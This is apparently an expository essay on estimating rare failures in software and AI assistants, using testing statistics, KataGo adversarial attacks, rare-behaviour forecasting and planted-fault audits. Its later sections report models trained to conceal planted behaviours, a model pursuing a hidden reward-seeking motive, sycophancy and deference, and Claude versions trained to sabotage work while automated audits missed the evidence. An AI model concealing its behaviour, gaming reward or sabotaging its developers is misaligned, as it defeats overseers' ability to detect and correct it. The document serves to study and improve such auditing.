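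A second example shows how quickly good intuition can lose its advantage. A program fails on 1.5% of real inputs: 1% in one large region and 0.1% in each of five small regions. The developer wants a failure rate of 1% or less. A searcher who knows roughly where the regions lie aims one test at each of the six. If the tests aimed at the small regions always hit them, the program is certain to meet the target. If those tests hit only half the time, which is still 500 times as often as a real query would, the program has a 4.1% chance of meeting the target, compared with 5.8% after six real queries. The search then has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, against 9% for the real queries, but to meet the target it must find either the large region, at which it aims only one test, or all five small ones.

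These examples concern a program whose failure regions the modeller has chosen. Developers don't yet know the faults in the programs they test, and similar programs have different faults. Pizza and Strigini therefore modelled a population of programs in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (1998). Each program has a 10% chance of containing each of ten large failure regions and a 90% chance of containing each of 20 small ones. A large region is 100 times the size of a small one, and the search is equally good at finding either.

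After 16,384 tests, failure search and operational testing give the same average failure rate, about a ninth of the rate before testing. But about 10% of the programs tested by failure search still have at least one large failure region, compared with practically none of those tested operationally. After twice as many tests, the average failure rate with search is less than a sixth of the rate with operational testing. However, 1.2% of the programs tested by search still have a large failure region, and these fail about as often as the average program did before testing.

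Pizza and Strigini found the same pattern with an idealised searcher who knows where every possible failure region lies, but not how large it is or whether the program being tested has it. After 40 tests the averages are equal, but 21% of the searched programs still have a large failure region, compared with 3.5% of those tested by sampling real use. They present these results as conjectures drawn from a few artificial examples. Still, a developer who ships one assistant gets one draw from such a population, and a good average does little to help its users if that assistant is one of the bad ones.

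### Attacks on Go programs

In the board game Go, the final score determines who lost, so nobody has to judge whether a move was good advice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. The attackers could query KataGo's neural network but could not inspect its weights. The best one won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs could still beat this attacker. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect.

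People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program on a public server, according to *Human games*, a web page that accompanies the research.

Ordinary play still gives a very different impression. When KataGo played Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, in 2026, the organisers gave Shin a handicap because humans can no longer compete with the top programs, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two, according to 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Someone who sampled games played on equal terms would rarely see KataGo lose and might never see a captured ring.

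In the model's terms, the ring attack is a region with a tiny failure rate in ordinary play and a high detection rate for a search designed to find it. Repairing it would barely improve delivered reliability against ordinary opponents, but an opponent who has read about the attack can steer every game towards it. The model holds input frequencies fixed, whereas publishing a failure can change them. If region B in the earlier example became as common as A because someone had shared it, the expected failure rate would be about 0.0014 after sampling and 0.0008 after search, ignoring any difference in harm.

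The Go research also tests the assumption that each repair removes a whole region. KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from the attack to the program's training, and the retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about 1,000 times as much per move as it needs to surpass humans.

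Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The ninth repaired version beat all eight attackers from earlier rounds, then lost 42% of games to the next one. Switching to a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, did not help much either, and the resulting program lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker. The repairs did make attacks harder. A separately trained attacker beat the ninth version in 81% of games when the program searched a moderate amount, but in only 4% when it searched eight times as much.

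The last attacker of the nine rounds also beat every earlier version of the program, so the weakness it exploited was there before the repairs. This is evidence against the suspicion of a commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* that training against attackers merely moves the weakness around, "like squeezing a balloon". Each repair seems to have removed only the part of the region that the latest attacker had used. If so, the formula for delivered reliability is too optimistic for both methods, because it assumes that every failure found leads to the removal of its entire region.

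It is unclear whether anyone has since fixed KataGo's weakness to ring attacks. The program's release notes from August 2024 up to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list no such fix, but one made through further training might not appear there.

### When reviewers disagree about what counts as a failure

Even in Go, what counts as a failure depends on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The attacker was then ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, because its stranded stones counted as still in play. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones, which would give KataGo the win. Wang and colleagues could still call this a defeat, because KataGo's developers had trained and configured it for the Tromp-Taylor rules.

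Frankl and colleagues assume that a specification exists that determines which outputs are failures, and that it stays the same throughout testing and repair. Their definition of a fix requires that the change add no new failures, which nobody can establish without such a specification.

In the earlier example, an assistant advises people on leaving work to care for a parent. One reviewer reports a failure whenever it helps someone plan their resignation without first urging them to reconsider. The developer retrains it to urge caution every time. A second reviewer then reports the new answers as failures because they lecture people who have already decided, and the developer reverses the change. The records now list two failures found and two repairs made, but the assistant is back where it started. If such questions make up 1% of use, the first repair lowered the failure rate by one percentage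 point by the first reviewer's standard and raised it by one point by the second's. Delivered reliability therefore has no single value here, and would still have none after a longer search.

Disagreement about severity causes a similar problem. In the two-region example, a reviewer who thinks a failure in B is 100 times as bad as one in A should prefer sampling, and one who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should prefer search, even if both accept every probability in the table.

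The model applies best to advice when reviewers with different standards would report the same failures. If an assistant invents a right to paid leave, its answer is wrong by either reviewer's standard. A change that prevents this error without making other answers worse is a fix in Frankl and colleagues' sense. A developer who wants to claim that repairs have made an assistant more reliable could count these fixes separately from changes that only some reviewers would call improvements.

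## Estimating the failures a search has not found

Frankl and colleagues' formulas need the failure rate of every region in a program, including regions that no test has hit. A tester cannot observe those rates, but the results of a search contain some evidence about them. If the latest tests keep revealing new behaviour, much more probably remains unseen. Researchers have found several ways to make numerical estimates from such evidence, mostly for problems where someone can say exactly what to count.

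### Behaviours that appeared only once

Ecologists who collect insects in a rain forest catch some species hundreds of times and miss many rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as the same kind of survey. Each test input is like an insect, and its species is the kind of behaviour it produces, such as a particular path through the program's code or a particular crash. The tester wants to know the discovery probability, the chance that the next test will produce a kind of behaviour not yet seen.

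Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a simple estimate of this probability while breaking German naval codes, according to *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds of behaviour that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 12 kinds each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the probability that the next test will show a new kind is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

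The estimate works because a test's behaviour is absent from the other 9,999 tests only if that test is one of the 12. Those 12 are 0.12% of the tests, and the next test should show a new behaviour about as often. The Fuzzing Book checks the formula on 2,000 simulated messages, each with a three-letter key drawn from a list on which some keys are much more common than others. 802 of the keys appeared only once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a new key.

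The estimate does not show how many kinds are missing. A probability of 0.12% could come from a dozen kinds that each turn up once in 10,000 tests, or from 1,200 kinds that each turn up once in a million. The estimate also does not show whether the missing kinds are harmful, so Böhme uses it as an estimated upper limit on residual risk. If every failure would count as a new kind, the next test is no more likely to reveal a new failure than to reveal a new kind.

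For a search that has found no failures, this limit can be looser than the one from the rule of three, which is 0.03% after 10,000 independent tests. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful once a search has found some failures, because the tester can then count only kinds of failure. If all 12 kinds in the example were failures, about one in 830 further tests would reveal a new kind of failure.

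The formula can give a "probability" above 1 when one test can show many kinds at once. A single reply about leaving work might contain an invented benefit and the wrong notice period, without accounting for the user's lack of savings. In software, one run of a program executes many blocks of code. If the first run executes 23 blocks, all have appeared exactly once, and the formula gives 23. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the tests that contain at least one such block. In their illustration, the 100th test reaches a large, unexplored part of a program, raising the number of blocks executed exactly once to 1,021. The old formula's estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, while theirs rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

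They compared the two estimates on eight real programs, and the median error of the new one was about a fifth of the old one's. The difference matters most to someone deciding when to stop testing. With the database program SQLite, a tester who wanted a discovery probability of one in 1,000 could have stopped after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes and the old one after almost six hours.

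Even the better estimate is a poor measure of how common bugs are, because most newly reached code contains none. In four programs with bugs that random testing could find within a day, Lee and Böhme's estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual residual risk, compared with 120 to 3,600 times for the old one.

### Searches that learn as they go

All these figures come from tests generated at random by a method that stays the same throughout. Most failure searches change how they generate tests as they proceed. A greybox fuzzer, a common tool for finding security holes, saves any input that reaches new code and alters the saved inputs to make new tests. People who test chatbots do something similar when they follow up on a weak answer.

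Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. A search that learns becomes more likely to find a given failure, so including its early tests makes the estimate of the current discovery probability too low. Suppose a tester sends an assistant 9,000 tidy questions about leaving work, and two kinds of failure appear once each. The tester then notices that the assistant loses track of facts buried in long messages, and 1,000 tests of that weakness produce ten more kinds, each seen once. The Good-Turing estimate for the whole record is 0.12%, but new kinds are now appearing in about 1% of tests.

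In Böhme's earlier experiments with a greybox fuzzer on six programs, the bias of the estimates shrank as tests accumulated. According to the 2021 paper, however, estimators designed for random testing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. A campaign may need to run orders of magnitude longer before the risk actually falls to the level they report.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two types of correction, which Lee and Böhme later tested against their own on the eight programs. The first counts only behaviours that appeared once since the fuzzer last saved an input. Its estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The second keeps a separate tally for each saved input and weights the tallies by how often the fuzzer uses that input. Its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70, which Lee and Böhme reduced to 33 by counting tests instead of blocks of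 code.

The last of the three is the safest, because an estimate that is too high wastes time, while one that is too low gives false confidence. But it can be far too high. A tester who waits for it to fall to one in 1,000 may continue until the true figure is about one in 33,000. These corrections also require a log of every time the search changed. A fuzzer keeps this log automatically, but a person who reads a reply and thinks of the next question usually does not.

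### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely one specified behaviour is to appear when a model receives far more queries than its developers tested. They use each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour. A query that produces a bad response once in 5,000 attempts and one that does so once in a billion will both almost always look harmless if the tester samples one response, but their elicitation probabilities distinguish them.

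Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%, although no individual query looks dangerous. But a few queries often account for most of the risk, so the forecasts focus on the highest probabilities.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Then they extend the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a straight line for many distributions if the test set reaches far enough into the tail.

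The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of about 10⁻⁶. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It should fall to 4.5 at 10,000 queries, a probability of about one in 32,000, and to about 3.4 at 100,000 queries, a probability of about one in 2,400. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could expect a query after release that is far more likely to elicit the failure than any in the test.

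The researchers tested this on four Claude models, two of them without safety training, using machine-written queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of these misuse cases. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

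An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the finding that 72% landed within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. A line fitted to ten points is also fairly uncertain, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result can change with the particular queries in the test set.

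The forecasts also assume that people will send the same mix of queries after release as in the test, but attackers who adapt to the model will send a different mix. In most of the experiments, a fixed sentence or keyword stood in for a harmful answer. Researchers can compute the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model, whereas measuring the probability of any harmful answer can take thousands of samples per query. A smaller experiment did use sampled answers, though a keyword still determined which ones counted. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

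### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to measure a small probability. Suppose an assistant answering the question about leaving work to care for a parent invents a right to paid leave in one reply out of 10,000. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of missing this error. The tester can instead sample from an altered copy of the model, called a proposal model, that invents the right in one reply out of five.

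Because the altered copy produces these replies 2,000 times as often as the original, the tester counts each one as 1/2,000 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 replies will contain about 200 of them, which add up to 0.1 of a failure, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. In general, if p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of reply x under the original and the proposal, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

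(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Averaged over many repetitions, this estimate equals the true failure rate if the proposal can produce every failure that the original can, but a single estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant also invents a tax credit for carers in three replies out of 10,000, but the proposal does so in only one out of 100,000. The total rate of invented entitlements is then four in 10,000. In 99 runs out of 100, the tester never sees the tax credit and reports about one in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate. In the remaining run, the tax credit appears, counts as 30 failures and raises the estimate to 3%. The tester has no warning that the usual estimate is too low, because the replies that would reveal the problem are missing from the sample.

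Several papers from 2026 describe attempts to find proposals that avoid this, or to do without one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collect examples of safe and unsafe text and compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes unsafe replies more common. To keep the weights p(x)/q(x) moderate, they can blend the altered model with the original, or switch to the original after the first few words.

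Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's own parameters by further training. They reward the model for moving towards the event and penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, with a stronger penalty when the weights become too uneven. This does not require examples of the failure, but the reward must favour all the important ways of failing. If it favours only some, the proposal will produce too few of the others, as with the tax credit above. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot rule out failures missing from it.

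Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. The model writes many replies in parallel, and at intervals a program groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. The program copies some replies in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some in the crowded groups, and adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. This puts more computation into replies that may fail, while the weights keep the final estimate correct on average.

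Multilevel splitting also proceeds in stages. If one in ten of the cases that reach each of six stages passes it, the probability of passing all six is one in a million, and a tester can estimate each one-in-ten chance from a modest sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this method to a model's internal activations, moving them step by step towards values that would make the model choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word).

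| Method | Test events | Rarest events with known rates | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal model | Harmful replies from five small open models, and flattery and false statements from two | About 1 in 10,000 | Matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Weighted ensemble | Toxic stories from a tiny model, and harmful replies from two larger ones | About 1 in 80,000 in the main example | Average of 40 runs within 1% to 4% of the reference in that example, with the best settings |
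| Multilevel splitting | One chosen next token, over random inputs to models of one to four layers | About 1 in a billion | Beats or ties with its main rival if errors in both directions count equally |
| Iterative unalignment | Mostly whether a chosen token appears in the output | About 1 in a billion | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million |

The small errors in the second row are for an average of 40 runs. The spread between those runs was larger than the probability being estimated, so a tester who did only one run might get a very different estimate. For harmful replies from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, averages of five runs were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the steered proposal with the same number of samples.

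Parulekar and Liu found that their ranking of methods reversed when they penalised underestimates more heavily. The main rival then scored better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that bias, while one deciding where to send a limited number of auditors might not.

The most impressive results for rare events involve the simplest kind, the appearance of a given token. For events with a probability below one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues report that iterative unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. They could verify this because the probability that a token appears can be computed accurately from the model's next-token probabilities. If someone had to read each reply to judge whether the event occurred, confirming a rate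 of one in a billion to within about 10% would take roughly 100 billion samples. The tests therefore don't show how well the method would estimate equally rare failures of advice.

Apart from the work on multilevel splitting, these papers estimate the probability of failure for one fixed query. Angell and colleagues show that such an estimate may be a poor guide to similar queries. They had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the target, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one example, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. Someone estimating how an assistant handles the job question would need many versions of it, in words that real users might choose. If the set of queries is representative, the estimates for each one can be used to make the kind of forecast that Jones and colleagues make.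 Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst risks among rewordings they had held back.

### Why a lower bound cannot certify rarity

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, uses a proposal model for a different purpose. It trains AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, nearly every attempt fails, so an agent gets almost no feedback. Schwettmann says in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that sampling from a separate proposal model provides a smoother measure of progress, which Transluce calls the propensity bound. Transluce describes it on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language.

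A lower bound does not limit how high the frequency could be. In the example of invented entitlements, a tester who knows about the paid leave but not the tax credit can conclude that the assistant invents an entitlement in at least one reply out of 10,000. The true rate is four in 10,000, but the conclusion would still be correct if the rate were 1,000 in 10,000. A high lower bound therefore refutes a claim that a behaviour is rare for the given prompts. A low one does not support the claim, because the proposal may have missed most of the ways in which the behaviour occurs.

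Training an agent for longer may raise the lower bound, but when the bound stops rising, the tester cannot tell whether no failures remain or the agent cannot find the rest. To certify that failures are rare, the tester needs an upper bound, such as the one the rule of three gives for independent samples. The propensity bound also concerns the prompts the agent has written. Schwettmann says that techniques for finding such situations do not show how likely those situations are in the real world, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulations of users.

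### What someone must define before counting

Every method in this section assumes that testers have either an agreed way to sort outputs into kinds or a yes-or-no test for one behaviour. Testers of ordinary software can record which code ran, and a keyword may be enough to test for a dangerous substance. Angell and colleagues tested for flattery by having a judge rate each reply from 0 to 100 for flattery and for coherence, then counting the replies that scored at least 50 on both.

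The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes another forecasting method, which measures failures in modified models that fail often and extrapolates to the rare case. According to the post, any pass-or-fail check can define the behaviour, even a whole red-teaming procedure whose result is whether it found anything harmful. Such methods therefore apply widely, but someone still has to supply the check.

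Three analysts can correctly apply the Good-Turing formula to the same 10,000 replies to the job question and get different estimates, because they sort the replies differently. The first sorts them by what they recommend: resign, stay, take leave, or talk to the family first. Each kind appears hundreds of times, so the estimate is zero. The second also distinguishes the reasons given and the facts left out, finds 300 combinations that appear only once, and gets 3%. The third treats every different wording as a new kind and, if no two replies are identical, gets 100%.

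A coarse sorting also undermines the estimate, which puts an upper limit on residual risk only if each new failure counts as a new kind. If replies that cite a real right to leave and replies that invent one both count as "take leave", the assistant can start inventing rights without any new kind appearing in the record. To use the estimate, the analysts would have to agree on a sorting that separates acceptable replies from failures, which is the judgement they already lacked.

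The yes-or-no methods avoid the sorting but need a definition of failure, and the answer can depend heavily on the threshold that definition sets. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, counting a story as toxic at a score of 3 instead of 5 raised the probability of a toxic story from about one in 23,000 to one in 3,500 for the same model and prompt. Reviewers who disagree about whether an assistant should urge caution before someone resigns could differ just as much about its failure rate.

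A tester who expects such disagreements can at least report a separate figure for each standard. Liu and colleagues reused the same samples after widening the definition of toxicity. The best version of their method, which groups early drafts by the model's internal activations, stayed within 3% of the reference on average. Two methods that used proposals tuned to the narrower definition gave estimates about 60% too low under the widest one, because those proposals seldom produced the stories that now counted as toxic. This is a practical reason to sample from the original model when testing advice, since reviewers may revise the rubric after reading the first replies.

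Some failures in replies to the job question do allow a yes-or-no test, though whoever applies it can still make mistakes. If the user names a country, a lawyer can list its current leave entitlements, and the test is whether the reply claims one that is not on the list. If the user mentions having no savings, the test can be whether the reply recommends resigning at once without mentioning income. Reviewers would have to decide beforehand whether "make sure you can manage financially" counts as mentioning income. Other candidates are a telephone number that does not belong to the named charity, or a wrong calculation of how many months a stated sum will last.

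No comparable test exists for whether a reply gave enough weight to the time left with the mother, or whether it pushed a hesitant person towards a decision. Schwettmann says that people struggle to agree even on a definition of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Transluce has built a tool that turns a rough description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric, which experts can criticise.

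Testers can estimate the rates of several narrow failures and combine them. Suppose an assistant invents an entitlement in one reply out of 10,000 and ignores the user's lack of savings in one out of 2,000. At least one reply in 2,000 is bad, and slightly more if the two failures seldom occur together. Each further failure that reviewers define can raise this lower bound. The method cannot give an upper bound on bad advice in general, because it counts any kind of bad advice that nobody has defined as zero.

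## Experiments with planted failures

Counting the failures that reviewers have defined does not show what else a search misses. One way to find out is to plant a failure in a system and count how often searchers who do not know what it is find it. For example, a developer could alter an assistant so that it invents a right to paid leave whenever someone mentions a sick parent, then ask ten testers to examine it. If only two report the invention, a report of no failures from similar testers on the unaltered assistant deserves little trust.

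The altered assistant is the positive control needed to interpret a clean result. It also avoids part of the oracle problem, because whoever planted the bad advice can tell whether a tester has found it without having to define good advice. The testers don't know what was planted, so they must both trigger the failure and recognise it.

### Mutation testing

Programmers have long checked their tests this way. Richard Lipton proposed the idea, called mutation testing, as a student in 1971, and published it with Richard DeMillo and Fred Sayward in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these altered copies, or mutants, that fail at least one test.

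Suppose a program pays an allowance to applicants who are carers and have a low income, and a mutant replaces "and" with "or". An applicant who meets both conditions gets the allowance from either version. To expose the mutant, a test needs an applicant who meets only one condition, and it must also check whether the program pays. A set of tests can run every line of a program and still miss most mutants if it checks few of the results.

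Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can expose them, and it can take a lot of work to distinguish them from mutants that the tests should have caught. Mutation testing also assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones. It is hard to see why either assumption would hold for a language model, whose faults come from training rather than a programmer's mistakes.

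### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment of this kind with language models. It uses 56 altered versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several are typical failures of advice, such as flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, or encouraging them to become emotionally attached. Another is a slight bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions.

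The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and followed each with two kinds of training to make the model less likely to admit the behaviour, which gave four models per behaviour. One kind of training was more effective than the other. The researchers confirmed that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour well above the original model's rate, so none was like a mutant that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged.

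The searcher was an AI agent that, in its basic form, could only talk to the model and set the instructions the model received before a conversation. It then listed up to ten suspected behaviours, and a second language model, which was given the planted one, checked whether any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. The basic agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. The most effective tools had another language model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and showed the agent all the responses.

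The basic agent reliably found behaviours that appear in nearly every conversation, such as flattery. It rarely found a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, because the model treats everyone else normally. One tool makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and this model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried claiming to work there, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

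Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half the models learned it from documents describing an AI that behaves that way, and half from sample conversations. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the less effective concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the more effective concealment training, although both groups contained the same 14 behaviours.

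On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools made the agent perform worse, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool reached 58.0% overall, so it must have raised the success rate by at least 29 points on average across the other three groups. A developer who tried it only on those three would badly overestimate how much it helps on the hardest group, and nobody knows which group a natural failure would most resemble.

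### Finding an assistant that agrees with mistakes

Deference to users who are wrong is probably the planted behaviour most relevant to the job question. A user might write that the law guarantees carers six months' paid leave, and a deferential assistant would build its advice on that mistake. The basic agent found this behaviour in 17 of 64 runs. It succeeded in 41 of 64 when it also had transcripts from Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model holds hundreds of probing conversations with the target and another scores them. Deference appears only when a user says something false, so an agent that asks neutral questions will miss it. Petri's transcripts may have helped because they contain more false statements from users.

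The 64 runs cover only four models, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 64 different models would be. Petri was also not a general improvement, since agents with Petri did five points worse than the basic agent across all the behaviours on the easiest group of models. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the basic agent did, and half of these agents asked about suspicions in those summaries, such as that the model was trying to preserve itself.

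Agents also missed failures that the search had reached, because they misread good evidence. One planted behaviour makes a model grow more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

### Repeated searches for one hidden motive

In 2025 Anthropic had one team plant a hidden motive in a model and asked four other teams to find it. The model had been trained to favour whatever its training's scoring system was likely to rate highly, even where users would not want it. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe, with the explanation that this added depth of flavour. Such oddities were easy to notice, but it was harder to work out the one motive behind dozens of them. Three of the four teams succeeded.

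A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents. A single investigator solved the game in 13% of runs, and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When many investigators worked in parallel and another agent pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. With four independent investigators, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 43%. Pooling many of them should therefore have done better than 42%, so the pooling agent probably passed over some correct answers.

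Anthropic tested two other agents on different models. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already described, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. That description makes its task much easier than the investigator's. The other searches broadly for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many transcripts that a person then had to review.

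The investigators in the hidden-motive game had relied heavily on searching the model's training data, which may not help with a natural fault. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the game without that data. Investigators won less than 3% of the time with older tools and 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool that translates the model's internal activations into text. However, the translations sometimes contain invented details.

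Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes an altered model describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. That lead may not be real, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their own best tool in their revised results. The add-on described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, so the agent must often have failed to pick out the correct description from among wrong ones.

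*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a tool that pushes a model's activations towards honesty. The agent found the planted behaviour in roughly 83% to 91% of runs with the tool and 42% to 44% without it. These figures cover only the models that learned from documents, which are the easier half of AuditBench.

Stronger investigators may also find more. The agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025.

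### What a clean audit would be worth

Suppose a developer audits a new assistant with a search as good as AuditBench's basic agent, and the search finds nothing. If the search never raises a false alarm, the formula for clean results multiplies the odds that the assistant has a fault of this kind by 1 − 0.355 = 0.645. A developer who started from even odds would still put the probability of a fault at 39%. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

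| Search and fault | Success rate | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a fault, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, all behaviours | 35.5% | 0.645 | 39% |
| Best tool, all behaviours | 58.0% | 0.42 | 30% |
| Average across tools, hardest group | 22.2% | 0.78 | 44% |
| Basic agent, deference | 26.6% | 0.73 | 42% |
| Agent with Petri, deference | 64.1% | 0.36 | 26% |

Repeating the audit helps less when the agent tends to miss the same faults each time. If the basic agent had a 35.5% chance of finding any given fault in each run, seven clean runs would cut the odds that a fault is present to less than a twentieth of their original value. But if it found the same 35.5% of faults every time and never found the rest, the odds would stay at 0.645 of their original value after any number of clean runs. AuditBench's results fall between these extremes. The agent finds flattery almost every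 time, but in one of the models it found opposition to AI regulation in only one run of 16.

All these calculations are only illustrations, because AuditBench did not measure clean results or false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent is told this and asked to finish with close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many. Such an agent would probably list suspicions about a sound model too. The 35.5% is the chance that the right answer appears somewhere on the list, not the chance that an auditor would reject a faulty model and pass a sound one.

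An agent that lists ten guesses can also be right by luck. If it guessed flattery every time, without sending any messages, it would be right for four of the 56 models. Someone who had seen the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time, more often than the best tool. The agent didn't have that list, but a language model may well be able to guess some of the faults that researchers like to plant.

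Knowing there is something to find gives the agent a reason to keep looking, which an auditor of an ordinary model might not have. The grader had a bigger advantage, because it was given the planted behaviour and only had to compare the guesses with it. Model graders make mistakes even in this comparison, but it is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar pattern in someone's advice is a fault.

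### Audits that include sound models

To measure false alarms, researchers must also test models without the fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two without this training. The team ran Petri on all five with the settings of a real audit, which starts conversations from about 700 different instructions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the other two.

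Five models are too few to measure the error rates precisely. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and clearing both sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, since Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

Without the human auditor, the automated agent identified only one of the three. It almost always flagged the sabotage when summarising individual transcripts, but its overall report omitted this evidence for the other two models, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the sound models. All five models misbehaved in miscellaneous ways, and the averages hid a few damning transcripts among many mildly bad ones. The human auditor found the damning ones by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Similarly, someone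 testing an advice assistant could miss a few invented entitlements among thousands of slightly tactless replies.

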